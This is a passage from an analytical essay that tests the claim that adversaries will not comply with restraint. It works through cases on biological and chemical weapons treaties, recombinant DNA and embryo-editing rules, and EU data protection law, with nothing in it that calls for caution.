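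South Africa also cheated. It ratified the convention in 1975 and started a secret programme called Project Coast in 1981, which supplied poisons and germs for assassinating opponents of apartheid.

### The invented American programme

Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how the United States fed Moscow false reports that a hidden American germ-weapons programme had continued after Nixon's announcement. Some of the reports went through Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who was secretly working for the Americans. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own germ-weapons work in January 1973, at about the time these reports were arriving.

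In a similar operation, the FBI used an army sergeant named Cassidy to persuade Soviet intelligence that America had a large chemical weapons programme, and to lead Soviet chemists into fruitless research. Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, drawing on David Wise's book about the case, reports the view that the scheme backfired by encouraging the Soviets to develop deadlier chemical and biological agents.

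The evidence that deception caused the Soviet build-up is weak, because it rests mainly on timing. The Soviet programme was already more than forty years old, and Soviet biologists had their own reasons to want military money for genetics. Moscow also had reason to be suspicious without false reports. In January 1970, during a follow-up review on toxins, Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell that America was doing only defensive research, and Vannoy said it could not without "fairly full inspection". At that point, the visible signs of Nixon's decision were a cut of about one-third to the research programme at Fort Detrick and unsettled plans for Pine Bluff.

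The deception probably strengthened a suspicion that Soviet officials already had. It was still a strange thing to do if the two countries were in a stag hunt, because American intelligence was working to destroy Soviet trust while American diplomats were asking for it.

### Did the United States lose by giving up its weapons?

Supporters of the Joint Chiefs could argue that the Chiefs turned out to be right. For about twenty years the Soviet Union had a large germ arsenal, while the United States had none and knew little about the Soviet one. Vannoy had argued in 1969 that a country needs offensive weapons to test its defences, and a bigger American programme might have given scientists a better idea of what drug-resistant anthrax could do. The convention may also have made Western governments less watchful. If the superpowers had then cut their nuclear forces deeply, as Vannoy imagined,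 the gap in germ weapons could have become dangerous.

But an American germ arsenal would have solved none of these problems. The United States lacked intelligence about the Soviet programme, vaccines against the new strains and a right to inspect, and it could pursue all three without stockpiling anthrax. It still had its nuclear deterrent, and Soviet planners who expected to use plague after a nuclear exchange would hardly have been deterred by American plague. The Soviet Union had also run its own programme throughout the years when America had one, and nothing suggests that it would have stopped if Nixon had kept the American one.

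In terms of the first section's tables, the gain that America gave up was close to zero, so restraint was the better choice even against a rival certain to defect. The country saved a little money and no longer risked an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. It also stopped giving other governments a reason to want biological weapons of their own, though it is hard to say how much that was worth. Cross and Klotz report that almost every country that once had an offensive programme has abandoned it, but they think the main reason is that the weapons have so little military use. If they are right, the convention was not the main cause.

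Effect is the hardest of the three questions to score. The convention was supposed to rid the world of biological weapons, but the largest programme, the Soviet Union's, was growing until 1992. Little of that growth seems to have been a response to Nixon's decision, so it isn't leakage in the strict sense. Still, the Soviet Union was the only rival that could have used such weapons against America on a large scale, and its cheating cancelled most of what the treaty promised. For biological weapons, the claim was right on behaviour, probably right on effect, and wrong on inference.

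The convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators drafted an agreement in the 1990s that would have allowed investigations and random site visits, but the George W. Bush administration pulled out of the talks in 2001. The Obama administration did not return to the draft.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Nixon kept the United States' chemical weapons in 1969 because most of his advisers thought they were a deterrent. Nerve gas acts quickly, so troops who fear an attack have to fight in masks and heavy suits. If only one side has gas, only its enemy has to wear them. A government giving up these weapons would therefore want to know that its rivals had given them up too.

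The United States could also hope to find out if an adversary kept chemical weapons, because an army needs such large quantities of them. Vannoy said that an adequate capacity to retaliate required 8 tons per division per day. The United States had about 30,000 tons in storage, while Wheeler measured its biological stocks in pounds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Members declare their stocks and weapons factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that members destroy both. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle substances on the convention's three lists. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. No member demanded one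 in the first 25 years. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined, much as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs.

When the treaty reached the US Senate floor in April 1997, Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the countries Americans had most reason to fear would stay out, or would join and cheat. He wanted to keep the United States out until Russia, China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had ratified. Supporters replied that Congress had ordered in 1985 that most of the American stockpile be destroyed, so the country would be disarming with or without the treaty and might as well get inspections of everyone else in return. The Senate removed Helms's conditions and approved the treaty 74 to 26, but required a yearly report on compliance, as the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C)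 Report* (2022) notes. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) mentions critics who still make a similar complaint, that such treaties restrain America too much and its adversaries too little.

China ratified the same month, Russia and Iran did so before the end of the year, and Libya joined in 2004. Iraq waited until 2009 and Syria until 2013. North Korea has still not joined. Four of the seven countries therefore joined within ten years. The treaty had 193 members by December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

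Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia declared the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, sixteen years after its original deadline. That completed the destruction of all declared stocks worldwide, but it did not rule out undeclared ones.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American airstrikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and then violated it. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons after the declared stockpile was gone. OPCW investigators proved it, and member states then tried for years to make Syria comply, without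 success.

A serious search for the rest of Syria's chemical weapons began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that its team had found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, along with thousands of pages of documents, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new government is cooperating, but the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

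Russia is a more serious case, because it had the largest declared stockpile and is a nuclear power that nobody can threaten with airstrikes. Britain accused it of using novichok, a nerve agent, in the attempted murder of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports an American finding that Russia, Syria, Iran and Myanmar had failed to keep their commitments under the treaty. The invasion of Ukraine brought further accusations. In May 2024 the United States said Russian troops had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, and in March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* condemned Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals".

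Sources differ on how firmly the use of chemical weapons in Ukraine has been established. FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents it as a conclusion of the OPCW. In its reports of 2024 and early 2025, the OPCW confirmed only that samples from the front contained a riot-control gas, which the treaty bans as a method of warfare, and did not say who had used it. SIPRI still describes chemical weapons use in both Ukraine and Sudan as alleged.

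Helms was right about North Korea and Syria, and the evidence against Russia is strong, though he had expected Russia to be a problem sooner. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) says that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, although many of those in Syria died before it joined the treaty. The known cheating is small, though, when measured by stockpiles. Syria's entire declared stock was less than 2 percent of what members destroyed, and cheats would have to be hiding or rebuilding some 36,000 tonnes to cancel half of the benefit. Counting tonnes somewhat overstates the treaty's success, since a few grams of novichok are enough for an assassination and many of the destroyed shells were old.

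The conclusion that the United States should stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention because adversaries would cheat was more clearly wrong. The United States gave up weapons that it had mostly decided to destroy anyway, and in exchange inspectors watched Russia destroy a larger stockpile. Staying out would not have disarmed Assad, and it would have left the United States without a vote in the organisation that investigated him. For chemical weapons, the claim was right that some adversaries would not comply, but wrong about the treaty's effect and about whether to join.

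## Genetic engineering and the editing of human embryos

The biologists who first worked with recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, held back before any government asked them to. Maxine Singer of the US National Cancer Institute explained the method to Congress in 1977, according to *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a record of hearings by the House Committee on Science and Technology. An enzyme cuts the DNA of, say, a fish at particular points. A biologist joins one of the pieces to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA from a bacterium, and puts the ring back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the fish DNA too, so within hours there is enough to study.

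The danger was that a bacterium carrying a harmful gene might escape. Biologists usually copied DNA in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford University to object to a planned experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1974 a group led by Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: making bacteria with new resistance to drugs or new toxins, and giving bacteria genes from animal cancer viruses. As far as Singer could learn, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume work with precautions matched to the risk. Fredrickson (1991) recounts the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American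 funder of medical research, later in 1975.

On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme. They banned some experiments, such as transferring the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing an altered organism outdoors. For the rest, they combined physical and biological containment, as Singer (1977) explained in *Testimony/California State Legislature*. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. Only four or five places in the country had a P4 laboratory. Biological containment meant using organisms too weak to live elsewhere. At its middle grade, the plasmid or virus carrying the foreign gene could survive outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times.

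The guidelines bound only scientists who took NIH money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but a private company could ignore them.

### The bills of 1977

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to close that gap in the 1977–78 session, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The best known was Senator Edward Kennedy's. It would have set up a federal commission to license laboratories, sent in inspectors and fined violators up to $10,000 a day, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* described it at the time.

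The futility claim appears only faintly in the House record. In 1976 the NIH asked for views on how universities should license patents on the new techniques, and whether licensees should have to follow the guidelines. In one reply, printed among the papers of the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, the writer predicted that American practice would be stricter than practice elsewhere, and warned that this would "serve no useful purpose" if most of the work then went abroad. A multinational company could easily do its research in the United States and its manufacturing in another country. The writer nevertheless thought it "a splendid idea" to make licensees comply.

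William Lowrance of the State Department told the House subcommittee in May 1977 that he doubted even a complete American ban would end the research everywhere. That doubt is the premise of the futility claim, but he still wanted the United States to set a good precedent and raise the matter in international forums.

The companies that could have moved mostly favoured a law. Ronald Cape, the president of Cetus, asked for federal legislation to cover private laboratories, provided that Congress didn't rush it. In testimony to the House Committee on Science and Technology, the drug makers' trade association called the basic framework of Kennedy's original bill sound, but disliked that companies would have to get approval for each project and disclose trade secrets. Drug companies thought they could meet federal rules better than other laboratories could, according to a press cutting filed with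 Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*.

University scientists fought the bills hardest. They objected that the bills would restrict their freedom and add paperwork. One senior biologist said that Kennedy's bill "smacks of Lysenkoism", a reference to Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose doctrines Stalin's government forced on geneticists.

### What other countries did, and what moved

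Other countries didn't try to take advantage of American caution. Singer told the California legislators that safety work had begun in every country capable of the experiments. Britain and Canada wrote their own guidelines, which broadly agreed with the American ones about which experiments were riskier, and she expected other countries to use one of the three sets. Fredrickson compares the British approach to common law, with a central committee developing minimum rules as cases came up. The Soviet weapons programme was the major exception. It made drug-resistant anthrax, the kind of organism that Berg's group had asked colleagues not to make.

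Most governments had little reason to refuse precautions. A dangerous microbe that escaped would first infect the laboratory's own staff and the surrounding town, so precautions were worth taking whatever other countries did, much as in the last table in the first section.

Biogen is the most likely example of work that moved abroad. The company, one of the first in biotechnology, began in Geneva in 1978 and had its first major laboratory there. Its founders included two Americans, Walter Gilbert and Phillip Sharp, but also Charles Weissmann, a leading Swiss molecular biologist. The account of the founding by Greater Zurich Area, a Swiss investment agency, gives no sign that American rules drove the choice of location.

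But in 1980 Biogen picked a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city with its own recombinant DNA rules, and obtained the first licence the city issued, according to MIT's *How to build a biotech renaissance*. When the city accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, Biogen's officials reminded it to put them back. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, which tells this story, also says that some young companies did look for lenient places, mainly in California. Biogen later agreed to sell the Geneva laboratory to the British drug company Glaxo (Nicholls, *Glaxo to Pursue Work of Biogen Lab*).

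### Why the rules were relaxed

None of the bills became law, and the NIH loosened its guidelines from January 1979. New evidence explains this better than foreign competition does. The 1976 guidelines were written largely without consulting experts on infection, who thought it very unlikely that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could start an epidemic. Daniel Nathans, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, explained to the House subcommittee that a microbe needs a whole set of specialised genes to cause disease, and that after decades in laboratories K-12 could barely establish itself in the gut. By 1978 scientists had carried out more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. They also lobbied hard, and Congress gradually lost interest.

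The revised guidelines exempted many experiments and lowered the precautions for others. By about 1982 the NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules roughly in parallel.

The NIH committee's actions in 1980 are evidence against a race to the bottom, which could also explain why governments relaxed their rules in parallel. A government loosening its rules for fear of foreign competition would free the most profitable work first. The committee instead took on more commercial work that year by starting to review companies' plans for large-scale production, while the rules for academic experiments were easing. Foreign competition also plays no part in Fredrickson's short history of the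 guidelines. Competition may have made some officials more willing to believe the good news, though the news really was good.

The futility claim was therefore wrong about behaviour. It was also wrong about effect, since nothing suggests that foreign laboratories cancelled half of the protection, though the protection was worth less than anyone expected because the danger was small. The inference was wrong too. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most. With hindsight, someone could argue that even this delay was too long because the experiments were safe, but that argument has nothing to do with rivals. Nor would research have been unrestricted without the guidelines. The voluntary agreement was weakening by 1976, and Fredrickson recalls local activists threatening to get the work regulated or banned town by town.

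### Edited babies

The same kind of restraint is harder to maintain with the editing of human embryos, because a clinic could sell the result to parents. The usual tool is CRISPR, an enzyme that follows a guide molecule to a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. It can cut in the wrong place, or change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. If the embryo becomes a child, that child may pass both the intended change and the mistakes to later generations.

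In 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A survey reported in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

No clear early statement of the futility claim has turned up for these bans. The closest is a remark by Cathy Tie, who announced an embryo-editing company in 2025. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency", which seems to imply that someone else would otherwise do it in secret.

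In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The case looked like a clear example of the claim that adversaries won't comply, with Western countries holding back and China going ahead.

But the Chinese government had not gone ahead. Its guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, although the penalties were weak. More than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned the experiment. The government charged He with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. China then strengthened its rules, which are now at least as strict on paper as those of the United States. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime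 punishable by up to seven years in prison, and ethics guidelines issued in 2024 rule out clinical use.

American companies have since looked for places with lenient rules. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, planned to begin human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it could potentially avoid American rules, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025), reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Bootstrap closed at the end of 2025 without reaching Honduras. Tie's company, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026, according to Undark (2026). A news article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing, attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict.

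Others are still trying to edit human embryos. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, describes a third company, Preventive, which hadn't said what diseases it would target. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Tie has founded another, Origin Genomics, which is testing gene repair in New York and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

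On the public record, the futility claim has been wrong about China's behaviour and wrong about the effect, since only three edited children are known. The bans don't fully explain that low number, because the technique is still unreliable and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The inference fails too, because an American clinic producing edited children in 2018 would have added to the harm without preventing He's experiment. The answer to all three questions is again no, though a single clinic in a lenient country could change the second answer.

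### What a profession can withhold

Governments did little of the enforcement in the early years of recombinant DNA research. Singer pointed out in 1977 that the threat of losing research money was "a powerful sanction not a trivial one". Her best evidence was that when the NIH guidelines prohibited material made under the Asilomar rules, scientists willingly destroyed it.

The NIH could penalise American scientists for work they did abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH investigated, and Cline's existing grants suffered, along with his chances of winning new ones for three years. The NIH had also funded some of the best European laboratories, including the one in Paris where François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked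 out how bacteria switch genes on and off, so its disapproval could matter to foreign scientists too.

Scientists are unusually easy to police in one respect, because they work largely for credit and have to tell people what they did to get it. He Jiankui gave himself away by announcing his result, and journals declined to publish it. A weapons laboratory like Biopreparat's doesn't need to disclose its work, because the state pays its staff and wants the work kept secret.

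Embryo-editing companies fall somewhere in between. They can raise money from rich investors and may one day earn it from parents, neither of whom needs a journal's approval. But they still want respected scientists and doctors to join them, and Manhattan Genomics recruited a prominent fertility doctor and two primate researchers as contributors. Whether others like them keep refusing will depend partly on safety. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage in new research that alarmed their colleagues. If editing at that stage proves reliable, many scientists may stop objecting, and only the law would then prevent the companies from selling it to parents.

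## European data protection law

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. The law applies to companies with customers in the EU, even if the companies are based elsewhere. A company that wants to use Europeans' personal data therefore gains much less by moving to a lenient country than a clinic that wants to edit embryos does.

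Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, from a medical record to the code that advertisers use to recognise a phone. A company needs a legal ground to use it. Consent is the best known, but others include a contract with the person and the company's own "legitimate interests", if the person's interests don't outweigh them. People can demand a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

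### Foreign companies and foreign countries

The GDPR covers companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Californian shop that sells to Germans must follow it for its German customers. The law also covers everything that a company's European offices do, wherever the customers live. A Berlin shop that sells to Brazilians must follow the GDPR for them too, while its Californian competitor needn't. So the law treats the two shops alike in Europe but can put the European one at a disadvantage elsewhere.

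The GDPR also restricts transfers abroad, because companies could otherwise avoid its protections by sending data to a country without privacy laws. The easiest way to transfer data legally is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that another country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Data can then flow there almost as it would within the EU. Without such a decision, the sender usually has to sign standard contract clauses with the recipient and check that the recipient's government can't override them.

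Japan set up an independent privacy regulator in 2016, accepted extra rules for data arriving from Europe, and received its adequacy decision in 2019. Such decisions can reward countries for adopting similar laws. The incentive resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans against non-members, but a country without a decision faces extra paperwork and legal risk rather than a complete ban.

The United States has no general adequacy decision. Instead, it has negotiated schemes that American companies can join. *The U.S. Must Draw a Line on the EU's Data-Protection Imperialism* (Bromund, 2018) describes the first two, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. A third scheme has operated since 2023.

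### What the critics predicted

Most critics expected the law to harm Europe itself. In March 2018 Wallace (2018), in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, predicted that it would put European firms at a disadvantage against North American and Asian ones while doing little for consumers. Two months later he went further, warning in an article summarised by ITIF (2018), a technology think tank in Washington, that the EU would find itself "out of the AI race that has barely started" if it kept regulating AI so strictly.

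Americans used a similar argument against following Europe's example. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in April 2018 that consent rules for facial recognition created a risk of "falling behind Chinese competitors", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The risk consultancy RANE warned in *AI Makes Personal Privacy a Matter of National Strategy* (2018) that moving to protect personal data would handicap the United States against China. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made the same argument against a federal privacy bill.

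Predictions that foreigners would ignore the GDPR are harder to find. A January 2018 column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, came close (IAPP 2018). It doubted whether companies could notify everyone whose data they processed, or whether anybody could enforce such a duty. Bromund, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wanted the US government to bar American companies from paying GDPR fines. He also complained that the EU cared only about American companies and saw "no problem" when data went to China or Russia.

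The US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, feared that the law would be too effective. *US commerce chief warns of disruption from EU privacy rules* (2018) reports his concerns about business, medical research and law enforcement on both sides of the Atlantic. His article, quoted in the Benton Institute's *EU data privacy laws are likely to create barriers to trade*, also raised concerns about "unnecessary barriers to trade", which suggests that he expected American companies to comply.

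### What other governments did

By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025). An average of 5.4 more countries had passed one each year since 2020. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, gives a lower figure, but both counts include most countries.

The GDPR is not the only cause of the spread of data protection laws. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and an EU directive of 1995 had already offered adequacy decisions. *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (Swift, 2023) reports that Greenleaf's count more than doubled in the twelve years to 2023, and the GDPR was in effect for only the last five of them. Its influence is clearer in the content of newer laws. In December 2024, for example, Albania's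 parliament replaced its 2008 law with one explicitly aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA thinks governments copy Europe partly because they share its concerns and partly to keep data flowing.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Mercer (2020), in *The Limitations of European Data Protection As A Model*, expected Congress to write one that would compete with the GDPR for influence abroad, but it hasn't. *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*, a trade guide, counts 24 states with comprehensive laws of their own, 20 of them in effect by July 2026. These laws generally demand less than the GDPR. Mercer explains that American law lets a company use data unless a particular rule forbids it, whereas European law starts from the individual's right to control it. Under most of the state laws, a company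 can therefore use ordinary personal data until the customer objects.

China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, and it took effect that November. Like the GDPR, it requires a legal ground for using personal data, gives people the right to see and delete their data, and covers foreign companies that serve people in China. The maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. In 2022 Chinese regulators fined Didi, a large ride-hailing company, about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking this law and two others on data and network security.

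A critic can fairly object that China copied the EU's text without accepting equal restraint. China's law formally applies to government bodies, but they need no consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to notify people if this would hinder their work. The main regulator is part of the party-state. The police can therefore keep watching people much as before. The EU, by contrast, has independent regulators, and its courts can strike down government surveillance, although member states keep wide powers over national security.

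How much the objection matters depends on which claim is meant. The claim that China would never accept limits on the state comparable to Europe's was right. But Zuckerberg and the Chamber of Commerce were talking about companies, and AI Now points out that China's data rules contradict the picture of Chinese firms with unregulated access to personal data. China also has elaborate limits on sending data abroad, and Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes three legal routes for sending it. European pressure explains little of this, since Beijing had its own reasons to want control over its technology companies and their data.

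### The Brussels effect

Governments can take years to copy a law, but companies may adopt a foreign standard at once if they want to keep their customers. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. She argues that it depends on five conditions:

- The regulating market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its officials have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules.
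- They choose stricter rules than other governments do, so a company that satisfies them usually satisfies everyone else.
- The target can't easily move. Investors can take their money elsewhere, but consumers in France stay in France.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to treat different markets differently.

The fifth condition decides whether people outside Europe benefit. A company that has already decided to stay in Europe will apply the European standard everywhere if

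profit lost per outside customer × number of outside customers < cost of running two systems

Suppose a software company has 10 million customers outside Europe and would lose €1 a year on each by applying European rules to them. If a separate system for them costs €15 million a year, it is cheaper to apply the European rules to everyone and lose €10 million. But a social network that would lose €5 a year on each of 1.5 billion users outside Europe would pay for a separate system, because the single standard would cost it €7.5 billion a year.

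Companies did split roughly along these lines in 2018. Microsoft, which makes most of its money from software and services, said it would extend the GDPR's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook, which depends on targeted advertising, moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which put them outside the GDPR's reach. Some American newspapers instead blocked European readers.

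Bradford also describes how the effect on companies can lead to new laws. Once exporters have paid to meet the European standard, they may ask their own government to adopt it so that domestic competitors bear the same cost. American technology companies have mostly not done this. Mercer notes that some that praised the GDPR lobbied to weaken California's law.

### TikTok and Clearview AI

In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, €530 million. TikTok had about 175 million users in Europe, and the Irish regulator leads on it because its European headquarters is in Dublin. The fine comprised €485 million for illegally transferring data to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers properly. Staff in China could access European users' data remotely, and TikTok had not shown that the data was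 protected there to a standard equivalent to the EU's, given what Chinese security laws let the authorities demand. TikTok had also told the inquiry that it stored no European data on Chinese servers, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there.

The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers, and the company appealed. It had already promised to spend €12 billion on European data centres and to let an outside security firm monitor access to the data. TikTok was a poor example of compliance, but it stayed within the regulator's reach and spent heavily to keep its European business. The case also counts against part of Bromund's complaint, although European regulators did concentrate on American companies at first. Their largest fine is still the €1.2 billion they imposed on Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023 over transfers to the United States.

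Clearview AI, a New York company, shows how hard it is to enforce data protection law against a company with no local assets. Clearview has copied tens of billions of photographs from the internet, and its software lets police forces search them for a face. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. As far as is publicly known, it has paid none of these fines. A British tribunal ruled in October 2025 that Britain's version of the law can cover Clearview's conduct, but collecting a fine would still be difficult because the company has no assets in Britain.

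The law has had some effect even in Clearview's case. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview's app, and the company now says in its defense that it does no business in the EU. Europeans can't be confident of getting their faces out of its database, but their own police forces are not supposed to search it. Few companies could follow Clearview's example, because few can sustain a business on Europeans' data without selling anything in Europe.

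### What the GDPR cost

Mercer cites an estimate that the world's 500 largest companies spent nearly $7 billion preparing for the GDPR. Researchers have since tried to measure how the law affected businesses that couldn't afford large legal departments.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model, they estimate that the law cut long-run app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third, mainly because of apps that developers never launched. The study's main weakness is that Google's store is global, so there was no similar group of apps unaffected by the law to compare against. Anything else that changed in the store in mid-2018 could account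 for part of the result.

For venture capital there is a natural comparison, the United States. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, calculated

effect = change in the EU − change in the United States

Comparing Europe with America removes whatever affected both places equally, such as a general boom. The study found that European technology start-ups closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week than they otherwise would have, and raised 39.6 percent less in the average deal. It covers only the law's first few months, when investors were most uncertain. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison would count that money twice, as a fall in Europe and a rise in America. Critics could reply that they had warned of exactly this shift.

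In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver (2024) compared European visits to the websites of 1,084 companies around May 2018 with visits in the same months of 2017. Recorded page views and recorded sales revenue each fell by about 12 percent. But the figures come from tracking software, which misses visitors who refuse tracking. Part of the fall therefore reflects people refusing tracking, which the law was meant to let them do, and only the rest is lost business.

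In a related study, the same three economists found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent just after the GDPR took effect, and that Google's share of the remaining market grew. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of the year. The law had temporarily strengthened Google, Silicon Valley's largest advertising company, even though many Americans saw it as an attack on Silicon Valley.

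### The proposals to loosen the rules

The best-known figure in the case for reform comes from a September 2025 speech by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. He said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for EU firms compared with American ones (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). That matches an estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), who used records from a large cloud computing company. They also found that EU firms had cut the data they stored by 26 percent relative to similar American firms. However, storing less personal data was one of the law's aims, and data is only one of a firm's costs.

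Draghi also said that the United States had produced 40 large AI models the year before, China 15 and the EU three. Wallace could call this a successful prediction. The GDPR has probably slowed European AI firms, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they are behind. Draghi's list of Europe's problems includes scarce funding for young companies, fragmented markets and industrial electricity at more than twice the American price. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, has its headquarters there.

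On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data, made it easier to train AI on such data without consent, and given companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach. The Commission gave competitiveness as its reason. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an official summary, refers to the "competitiveness challenge of the Union" and expects savings of at least €5 billion by 2029. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* also mentions pressure from the United States and China. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Draghi Dilemma* points out that only a year earlier, the Commission's own review had not called for large-scale reform.

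Member states have since removed some of the boldest changes. The position their governments agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Companies could still train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interests, but people would have a right to object. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that, so the GDPR remains unchanged for now. The companion proposal on the EU's AI law moved faster, reaching a provisional deal in May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

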